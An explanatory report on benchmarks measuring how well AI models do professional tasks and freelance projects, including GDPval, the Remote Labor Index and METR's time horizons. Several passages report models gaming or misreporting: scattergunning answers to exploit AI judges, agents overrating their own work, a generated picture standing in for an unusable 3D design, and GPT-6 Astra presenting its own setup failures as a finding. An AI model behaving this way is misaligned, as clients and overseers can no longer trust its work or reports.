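Mertens and colleagues started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and had GPT-4 estimate how much time a language model would save on each. They kept the 11,768 tasks with an estimated saving above 10 per cent, a much lower threshold than the 50 per cent that Eloundou and colleagues required. GPT-5 then turned the tasks into scenarios of about 150 words. Each scenario had to require only text and contain all the information needed to answer it.

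Five models each answered every scenario in at most 700 words. The raters, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that a scenario was realistic and typical of the task, then graded the five answers without knowing that AI had written them. Mertens and colleagues replaced about 43 per cent of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible estimates of how long a task takes.

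In one scenario, a restaurant's till has broken down and a waiter must write three bills for a table of five. Starters are half price before six o'clock, two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari, and food and alcohol are taxed differently. One model applied the discount to the calamari but charged the full $6 to each of those two bills instead of splitting it, so both were $3.24 too high. Another model got all three bills right. Both models produced tidy, itemised bills, so a rater had to do the arithmetic to find the error.

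In another scenario, a hotel manager has to staff a weekend with two housekeepers off sick on Saturday, a late linen delivery, a wedding, a broken lift and a limit of 760 working hours. Rule-based software could not have started on this request or the previous one. The weaker of two answers simply stated that its roster met the hours limit and the rest rules. The better one listed who would work when, and its hours add up to the 514 it stated.

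### How good the answers were

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how they thought a manager would see it. Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as automation, because the firm could use the answer without edits. They count a score of 4 to 6 as assistance, because the answer is useful but a person has to edit it.

| Score | What the rater thought | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
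| 1–6 | Someone would have to redo the answer (1–3) or edit it (4–6) | 40% |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

60 per cent of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7 per cent were of at least average quality and 27 per cent were superior. Few of the acceptable answers barely passed, and the top score was more common than a 7 or an 8. These figures include small models and models from as early as June 2023, so they understate what the best models could do at the end of the period.

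Results varied less between fields than the older theories of automation would suggest:

| Field | Usable without edits | Average time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
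| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Repair work ranks first only because the screening removed its physical tasks and left the written ones. Legal work has the lowest figure of the 22 fields, but that figure is based on just 600 ratings, compared with more than 5,000 for office support. Office support and management, the fields that include clerks and executives, are only eight percentage points apart. Frey and Osborne had put customer service representatives and chief executives much further apart.

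### Progress and the projection to 2030

In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70 per cent. Mertens and colleagues extended this trend to project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, depending on task length. They projected 85 to 96 per cent for work of at least average quality and 78 to 91 per cent for superior work.

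The projection uses odds, the number of successes for each failure. In the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted, the odds multiply by about 1.5 each year. A success rate of 60 per cent means odds of 1.5 to 1. Five and a half years of growth, from the middle of 2024 to the start of 2030, would raise them to about 14 to 1, or a success rate of about 93 per cent. Steady growth in the odds raises the success rate faster when it is near 50 per cent than when it is near 100 per cent.

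This projection assumes that models keep improving as fast as they did between 2023 and 2025. Mertens and colleagues consider that pace an upper bound, because spending on computing power may become unaffordable and progress in chips and algorithms may slow. But their data end with models released in August 2025, and scores on other tests have since risen faster than the trend they found. Even if the projection is right, a firm that sends 200 unchecked letters a day would send between 6 and 24 unacceptable ones.

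### What made the tasks easier

The 60 per cent applies only to tasks that passed the screening, and only to the part of each task that fits in writing. One O\*NET task for university teachers is to help students who need extra support outside class. The scenario describes a dyslexic student with an essay due the next day and asks for an outline of a 30-minute video call. A model can earn a 9 for the outline, but the task is to help the student, who may not understand the first explanation. Similarly, in much of management, a rating can cover the written plan for a difficult meeting but not the meeting itself.

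The scenarios also supplied everything the model needed to know. The waiter's scenario states who ordered what and that the manager had decided not to charge for the nachos. A real waiter has to remember the orders and find out about the nachos. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that gathering such information can be difficult or expensive for a firm, and that they measured what models can do, not what employers would find worthwhile. Missing context is one of the main things that make work messy, but they excluded it on purpose because a rater cannot fairly grade an answer when half the facts are missing from the question.

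Reliability is a bigger problem for an employer than the average suggests. Throughout the period, the best models reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less, while half of the ratings concerned tasks of 2.75 hours or more. Because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, requiring slightly more reliability cuts the feasible length from hours to minutes. A firm whose model succeeds four times in five still has to find the wrong answers, which in the restaurant means redoing the sums on every bill.

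The grades are less reliable than one might expect from 60,000 ratings. There were about as many raters as scenarios, so generally only one person judged each scenario. Individual differences in grading average out over thousands of people, but leniency shared by most raters would not, and someone with six months in a job may miss mistakes that a veteran would catch. The raters also had no human answer to compare with the model's, so they had to imagine what an average worker would produce.

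### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these weaknesses and compares models' work directly with that of experienced professionals. It covers 44 occupations, chosen from the nine largest sectors of the American economy because they pay the most in total wages within their sector and consist mostly of work on a computer. They include customer service representatives, lawyers, nurses, and general and operations managers, but not chief executives.

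Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Most tasks come with files to read, and the required result may be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a drawing as well as text. One task is to make a stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

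For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked the results without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. The writing could still suggest where a result came from, since OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name.

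In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached about 39 per cent, and GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, reached 12.5 per cent.

Models most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues fixed some of this by prompting GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting. It then inspected its work in 97 per cent of runs, up from 15 per cent, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A firm that tests a model without such guidance in the prompt may therefore underestimate it.

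Experts do not always agree about quality. Two human graders gave the same verdict 71 per cent of the time. When a new group rated comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23 per cent of their ratings favoured the model's version.

### The newest scores

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives the most recent scores against professionals. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 per cent. In seven months, the best model's odds of winning or tying rose sixfold, from slightly worse than even to more than five to one. The rise in the MIT data was 1.5-fold a year.

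Some of that rise may come from developers preparing their models for this kind of task. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval score would improve, and it did. Such training can still benefit employers, because a model that has practised making good spreadsheets makes better ones. But it is a reason not to expect equal gains on work that nobody has turned into a test.

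Models have continued to improve since April, but the newer results compare them with each other, not with professionals. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the same 220 tasks and gives each model an Elo rating, a chess-style score in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one will win. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports July ratings of 1,494 for GPT-5.5 and 1,760 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 82 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in most comparisons, today's best models very probably do so more often.

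How much more often is unknown. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with a rating of 1,866, but ratings are set relative to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed at 1,600, and the scale includes no human work. New models also don't always score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took only 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also omits GDPval from its professional results, which cover tests of longer workflows such as AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4 per cent.

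### The time it takes to check

A high win rate does not by itself show how much labour a firm saves, because someone usually has to read the result before using it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time for a simple arrangement in which a professional tries the model once, reviews its work and does the task by hand if the work is not good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the share of results that pass, and H is the time a person needs without AI. On the public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109 minutes.

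| Share of results that pass | Total time per task |
|---|---|
| No AI | 404 minutes |
| 39% (GPT-5) | about 360 minutes |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate) | about 175 minutes |
| 100% | about 114 minutes |

Only the GPT-5 row comes from Patwardhan and colleagues. The last two rows use their formula and assume that the model's speed and the review time stay the same. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a professional, yet it saved only 44 minutes out of nearly seven hours. With a better model, most of the remaining time would be spent on review. Even if the model were perfect, checking its work would take more than a quarter of the original hours, if someone had to do it.

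The review time may be too high, since the graders were comparing documents they had never seen, and a person who checks similar work every day gets faster. The calculation also leaves out the review that firms give their human staff's work. But it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes too. Experts rated about 29 per cent of GPT-5's losing results as bad or worse, including about 3 per cent as catastrophic, such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about three comparisons in five, nearly 2 per cent of all its results were catastrophic. That rate is for a model from 2025, and a win-or-tie score of 84.9 per cent doesn't measure how bad the other 15 per cent of results are.

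### What a single grade leaves out

Together, the two studies answer a narrow question that economists once thought decisive. Computers can now do some tasks even when the request is written in ordinary language and the answer has no single correct form. Models often produce work that an experienced person would accept, and GPT-5.5 matched or beat experienced professionals in most comparisons. This is nearly as true of managers' documents as of clerks'.

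Both studies nonetheless begin after someone has decided what needs doing. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting their prompts to 42 per cent of the original length, removing hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributes models' much worse results on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, to the same difference in prompt detail. Newer models may cope better with short prompts, but a vague request is still easier to work from than none. In OpenAI's own example, a lawyer may need to talk to the client before deciding that a legal brief is needed.

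A single grade also doesn't measure what happens after the first draft. Neither study included clients who changed their minds or colleagues who objected, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge. In the cracked kettle example, the clerk faces some of this when the customer writes back that the voucher is an insult. A model would then need to account for what the shop promised last time, and a second bad reply would do more harm than the first.

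The gap is wider for managers. In one of the longest MIT scenarios, which would take a person about a week, a training specialist must design a nine-month programme to prepare promising factory staff for leadership. The scenario specifies a budget of $150,000, the number of participants and the limits on time away from work, and requires a plan to measure promotions after six and twelve months. A model had 700 words to answer. The rater could judge whether the plan was sensible, but not whether supervisors would release their best workers on a busy shift, or whether anyone who finished the programme would be good at leading people.

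## Tests on whole commissioned projects

A client who commissions a project usually wants several things at once. Someone renovating a flat, for example, may want floor plans, a 3D model and pictures of the finished rooms. These have to agree with one another and open in the builder's software, and the client may refuse to pay if one is badly wrong. Researchers have begun to test language models on such work by running them as agents, which use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The agent receives a client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work.

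### The Remote Labor Index

The main test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the hiring platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After removing incomplete and unsuitable samples, they had 240 projects, including animations, architectural plans, product designs, music and data dashboards. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the longest took 450. The typical commission price was $200, but a few large commissions raised the average to $633 and the total to $143,991.

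Each project consists of the brief, the client's files and the work that the professional delivered. An agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. If the professional's work has small flaws, the judges must forgive similar flaws in the agent's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried judging the work with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

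The judges agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their grades were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. More reassuringly, Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every result the judges had accepted, and two of the team regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the judges had wrongly rejected.

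At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, from the company Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects. These were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2 per cent of the set's value. The other agents did worse, and GPT-5 reached 1.7 per cent. Many failures were crude. About 18 per cent of deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and 36 per cent were incomplete, including a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. In some sets of pictures, a house looked different from one view to the next.

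### What clients would accept

The projects that Manus's agent completed include a pair of Halloween advertisements for Facebook. The client supplied photographs of food and three lines of text about a sale, and the agent used an image generator to combine them. Each advertisement is a single flat picture, so a client can see at a glance whether it is acceptable.

A ring design was harder. The client had an engagement ring with a rectangular stone and wanted a 3D model of it with a marquise cut, which is pointed at both ends, plus realistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* showed three newer models' attempts. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than anything from earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center concluded that a client would not accept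 the work as finished.

The flat renovation was a real project too. The client sent a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted three bathroom designs, each with several pictures and the 3D file behind them. The brief also asked for six furniture layouts, plans for the lighting, sockets and floor finishes, and a clean tracing of the original plan. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of the new bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. Its 3D model was a malformed block without surface materials. Someone who saw only the picture would probably have been pleased, but nobody could have built the bathroom from the model.

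### From 2.5 to 15.8 per cent

| Best or notable agent | Date of result | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

Fable 5's first published score was 16.1 per cent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had assessed only 218 of its projects before the American government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, it would still have scored 14.6 per cent. Its score is now 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects. The latest results on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, date from July 2026 and don't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

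Part of the rise came from improvements to the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, which the Center for AI Safety upgraded a great deal. In the first tests, agents typically had an hour and used about $2.34 of computing per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which is more expensive to run. Because agents tended to overrate their own work, a second AI also criticised each draft until it approved it or the budget ran out.

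Better tools alone probably do not explain most of the increase. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) thought the first set-up had understated what models could do. But the index's developers told them that agents already had much more time and software when Claude Opus 4.5 was tested, and it still scored only about 4 per cent. Fable 5 later scored four times as much, with the help of the AI critic and a larger budget.

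With a score of 15.8 per cent, the agent is not yet a bargain. If every attempt cost the $150 limit, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average freelance price of $633. Most attempts cost less than the limit, so the real figure is lower. But the client would also have to identify the acceptable results without a professional's version for comparison.

### The judge that could not open the files

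A client could try to avoid this work by having another AI check the results. The Center for AI Safety tested this idea with an automated judge, an agent that opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center set the pass mark so that the judge accepted about the same share of work from four earlier models as people had. It then ran the judge on work from two models it had not used to set the pass mark.

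| Whose work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's success by a factor of about 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by about 2.3. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help researchers tell which of two agents is better. Its close match on the earlier models was not evidence of accuracy, because the Center had chosen the pass mark to produce that match.

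The Center thinks the judge failed because judging a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the room from several sides to find out that the bathroom picture was fake. Agents are still poor at operating such programs, so the judge missed the sort of mistake that the worker made. This problem may get worse as models improve. The agents of 2025 often produced broken files or childlike drawings, which almost any judge could reject. Newer agents' work looks finished, and its faults are harder to find.

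Messy outputs are generally hard to check automatically. If a job has one right answer, a program can compare the result with it, and the firm can safely send out whatever passes. A bathroom design has no single right answer, and if only a skilled person can check it reliably, the firm cannot take people out of the process simply by adding a second AI. This also makes it harder for developers to train a model on such work, because a model that learns from a lenient judge may learn to make things that merely look right.

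Models can also exploit the weaknesses of a judge that grades text. Mercor, a company that runs a test of office work called APEX-Agents, changed its AI judge to grade correctly when models "scattergunned", or offered many answers in the hope that one would be right (Mercor, 2026). To tune the new judge, Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 grading decisions by hand. The new judge caught far more scattergun answers, but it wrongly rejected 8 per cent of correct items, up from 5.3 per cent with a simpler judge.

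People are still quick at this kind of checking. On the Remote Labor Index, judges took an average of 11.4 minutes per judgement, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect the time to rise as the work improves and the flaws get smaller.

### Projects with an answer key

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, includes only projects whose results a program can check. More than 250 experts helped develop the test, and those who submitted projects drew on past work that had taken them days or weeks. The projects cover 55 fields, from finance to brain imaging, and most require professional software. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because nobody can say objectively whether the result is right. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because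 a program can compare the maps and characters with the original.

The test therefore keeps the long procedures and awkward software of real work but removes much of the mess from the output. Even so, agents' average rate of complete success on the hardest projects was below 1 per cent in June 2026.

Models have since done well on the public tasks. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. It fully completed 45.9 per cent of the 122 tasks, compared with 43.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks include calculating legal fees from a billing register, laying out a circuit board and finding out why a payment system has failed. Gemini scored 77.4 per cent when partly correct work received credit, so it got much of the work right even in projects it failed, though a client would still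 have had to repair them.

The scores apply only to this version of the test. On an earlier version with 147 public tasks, archived as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38.2 per cent with the same harness and effort setting. The model had not improved in between, so someone comparing the two leaderboards could mistake the change of tasks for progress.

### Eight attempts at the same accounts

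Accounting is a good test of whether this difficulty goes beyond design work, because accountants work mostly with text and numbers, and their tasks have definite right answers. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, each frozen as its accountants close the books for the month. The agent has to navigate the company's accounts, spreadsheets, documents and accounting software. More than 40 accounting professionals wrote the tasks, solved them and listed what a correct solution had to contain, with an average of 13.7 criteria per task.

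Mercor ran every model eight times on every task:

| Measure | Best result |
|---|---|
| Criteria met on a typical attempt | 56.4% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Tasks fully solved at least once in eight attempts | 21.5% (Meta's Muse Spark 1.1) |
| Tasks fully solved in all eight attempts | 2.6% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

For 58 per cent of the tasks, no model ever produced a full solution. The last row of the table may worry employers most, because an accountant would still have to check every month's work if a model closed the books correctly in March and wrongly in April.

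Among the three best models, about seven in ten of these failures came from errors of reasoning rather than missing information. For example, an agent might notice early on that two figures disagreed but leave the correction out of the final accounting entry. A larger budget also made a difference, though not for every model. Fable 5 met 11.8 per cent of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 56.4 per cent with $50, while Muse Spark scored almost as high as the latter for about $5 per run.

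On these accounting tasks, an AI judge agreed with experts on 97 per cent of gradings. This was easier than judging a bathroom project, because accountants had already solved each task and listed the facts the judge should look for. A firm would not have such a list for next month's accounts unless someone had already done the work.

### Why the same model scores 85 per cent and 6 per cent

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9 per cent of OpenAI's comparisons, but in only 6.3 per cent of the freelance projects. The choice of projects explains part of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing, business writing and advertising copy because models could already do many such projects, so including them would have shown little about progress. They also needed results that judges could inspect in a web browser. The remaining projects were mostly visual or audio work, in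 which models are weaker and have to use complicated software. An index that included writing would almost certainly give a figure higher than 15.8 per cent, which is therefore not an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do.

The grading standards also differ. OpenAI's graders chose the result they preferred, so a report with a small mistake can still beat the professional's. On the freelance index, one serious flaw is enough to make the whole project fail.

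Long projects also have more places for such a flaw to occur. Suppose a project has 14 parts and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent gets all 14 right in only 49 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per part, it does so in 87 per cent. Errors in real projects are not independent, since one wrong assumption can spoil several parts, but the calculation shows how an agent can do most of a project well and still rarely finish one. The accounting results suggest that the number of parts matters a lot, because agents did badly there without having to draw anything. On the freelance index, however, the hours a project took a person did not predict failure, so the number of parts cannot be the whole explanation either.

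Epoch AI found the same problem when it tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held agents to the standards they would apply to an employee on tasks such as designing charts and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, while a human designer drew a simple chart.

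The average would have been higher if Epoch had kept a task that a model could already do. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A model can score 65 per cent without automating anything if no single task meets the standard. Once one task does, the employer can hand it over while people still do the others.

### Epoch AI's objection

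Brand and Burnham argue that even a score near 100 per cent on these tests would not mean that AI could take over the jobs, because whole projects are still more self-contained than jobs. They reviewed the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents. In all three, the agent gets one fixed request and delivers one set of results. People at work usually find out what a client wants by talking to the client and revising drafts. They also have to take account of their company's policies and plans, which none of these tests includes.

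The freelance briefs are unusually clear. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each one contained everything needed to finish the project and asked the freelancers for anything missing. This makes the work easier, because the agent never has to discover that the client has forgotten something. But the instructions to the first agents also included the sentence "Do not ask any questions," which can make the work harder, since an agent that might have asked about the prongs on the ring had to guess.

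APEX-Agents has messier inputs. Its tasks imitate work in banking, consulting and law, and the agent must find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. In February 2026, the best model solved 30 per cent of these tasks, which would take an expert about two hours each. The task writers deliberately made them hard for models, so the result does not show how much of the difficulty comes from the messy files.

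Brand and Burnham expect agents with high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. Workers would spend less time making things and more time deciding what to make, delegating it and checking the results. This fits the bundle theory's prediction for strong bundles. The freelance index also leaves out the two jobs at opposite ends of the argument. Its rules exclude customer service because it requires contact with customers, and they exclude project management and anything that takes months to evaluate. A perfect score would therefore not show that an agent could deal with the owner of the cracked kettle, let alone run the shop.

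The objection is weaker for freelancers. Brand and Burnham accept that a self-contained brief is fairly realistic for freelance work, where the client often knows the worker only through one project. An employed designer who no longer draws charts may still attend meetings and advise colleagues, but a freelancer who sells logos one at a time has little other work, and could lose most of their income to agents that reliably complete such projects.

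## What happens as work gets longer and messier

Long work and messy work are different, but people who argue that AI cannot do senior jobs often treat them as the same thing. Translating a 900-page manual is long and fairly tidy, while calming a furious customer takes ten minutes and is messy throughout. Models can do longer tasks every year, so they will probably be able to do senior jobs eventually if length is what keeps them out. But if the obstacle is messiness, progress on long, tidy tasks is weak evidence about those jobs.

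### How errors compound

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in only 37 per cent of attempts, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to about 90 per cent. Running a company for a year takes far more than 100 decisions, so on this calculation even a very reliable agent would almost certainly fail.

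The calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the work. People make mistakes all day and put most of them right. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step and r is the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, the chance of getting through n steps is

(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

For an agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, this gives:

| Steps | Repairs no mistakes | Repairs 90% of mistakes | Repairs 99% of mistakes |
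|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes can work through ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. But it can only repair mistakes that it notices and can undo. A programmer whose code does not run sees an error message within seconds and can go back to yesterday's version. A chief executive who hires the wrong sales director may not realise for a year, and customers may have left by then.

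Models have become better at recovering from their own mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sorted failed attempts at software tasks by cause. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32. On one debugging task, an older model put a backslash in the wrong place and never fixed it, while a newer one botched a similar edit several times and then rewrote the whole file. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting work without checking it, though the tasks o1 failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed.

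### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues wanted a measure of ability that worked for both weak and strong models, so they used how long a task takes a person. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as picking which of four file names is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing share trades by a factor of 30. Agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

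For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50 per cent, so the agent succeeds half the time when t equals h. This h is called the agent's time horizon. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over those six years, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

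A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repetition does not make a task longer, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them. By this definition, a clerk who answers 5,000 complaints a year does short tasks all year, while an executive whose choices in June depend on what happened in March is doing a long one.

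Employers usually need more than a 50 per cent success rate. The task length at which agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded half the time. Part of the problem is that the horizon is an average, so it doesn't show which tasks are safe to hand over. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A firm could hand over the first third at once if it knew which tasks they were.

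The hours also reflect a newcomer's pace, because METR's testers had the right skills but had never seen the project. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with METR's own programmers on a few real repairs to METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, not the insiders'. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours would take an experienced employee between about half an hour and an hour and a half. One repair, adding simple comments to ten files, took an insider less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the models failed at it all 30 times.

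Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. A METR researcher who worked on the paper wrote in a January 2026 note that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. This may help explain why agents did so badly on freelance design projects.

### How long the horizon is now

By early 2026, the test could no longer measure the strongest models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

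METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. Starting from 40 hours, models would reach it in mid-2027 at the new pace.

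The growth rate of the time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But if METR's figures for those times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

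Doubling the time horizon is also a bigger improvement in some ranges than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with task length. For the models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

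### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues also tested messiness separately from length. They listed 16 factors that might make real work harder than their tasks, then scored every task longer than about a minute from 0 to 16 by counting how many factors were present. The table applies some of these factors to the kettle complaint and to a chief executive's decision to enter a new country. Its entries are illustrations, not METR's ratings.

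| Factor | Kettle complaint | Entering a new country |
|---|---|---|
| An early mistake can do permanent harm | Rarely | Yes |
| The work uses up something limited | No | Yes, money and goodwill |
| The surroundings change while the agent works | Hardly | Yes, prices and rivals |
| It is hard to tell what caused a result | No | Yes |
| Others take advantage of weak decisions | Sometimes, if a claim is false | Yes |
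| The instructions leave out how success is judged | Partly | Yes |
| The agent must find out things it could not know | Yes, the order number | Yes |

Other factors include coordinating with others in real time, having no ready-made way to check the answer, and facing an unusual situation. The executive's decision has nearly all 16 factors, apart from two about an agent changing its own code or abilities.

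METR's tasks were much cleaner than that, with an average messiness score of 3.2 and none above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even among METR's tasks, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length left unexplained.

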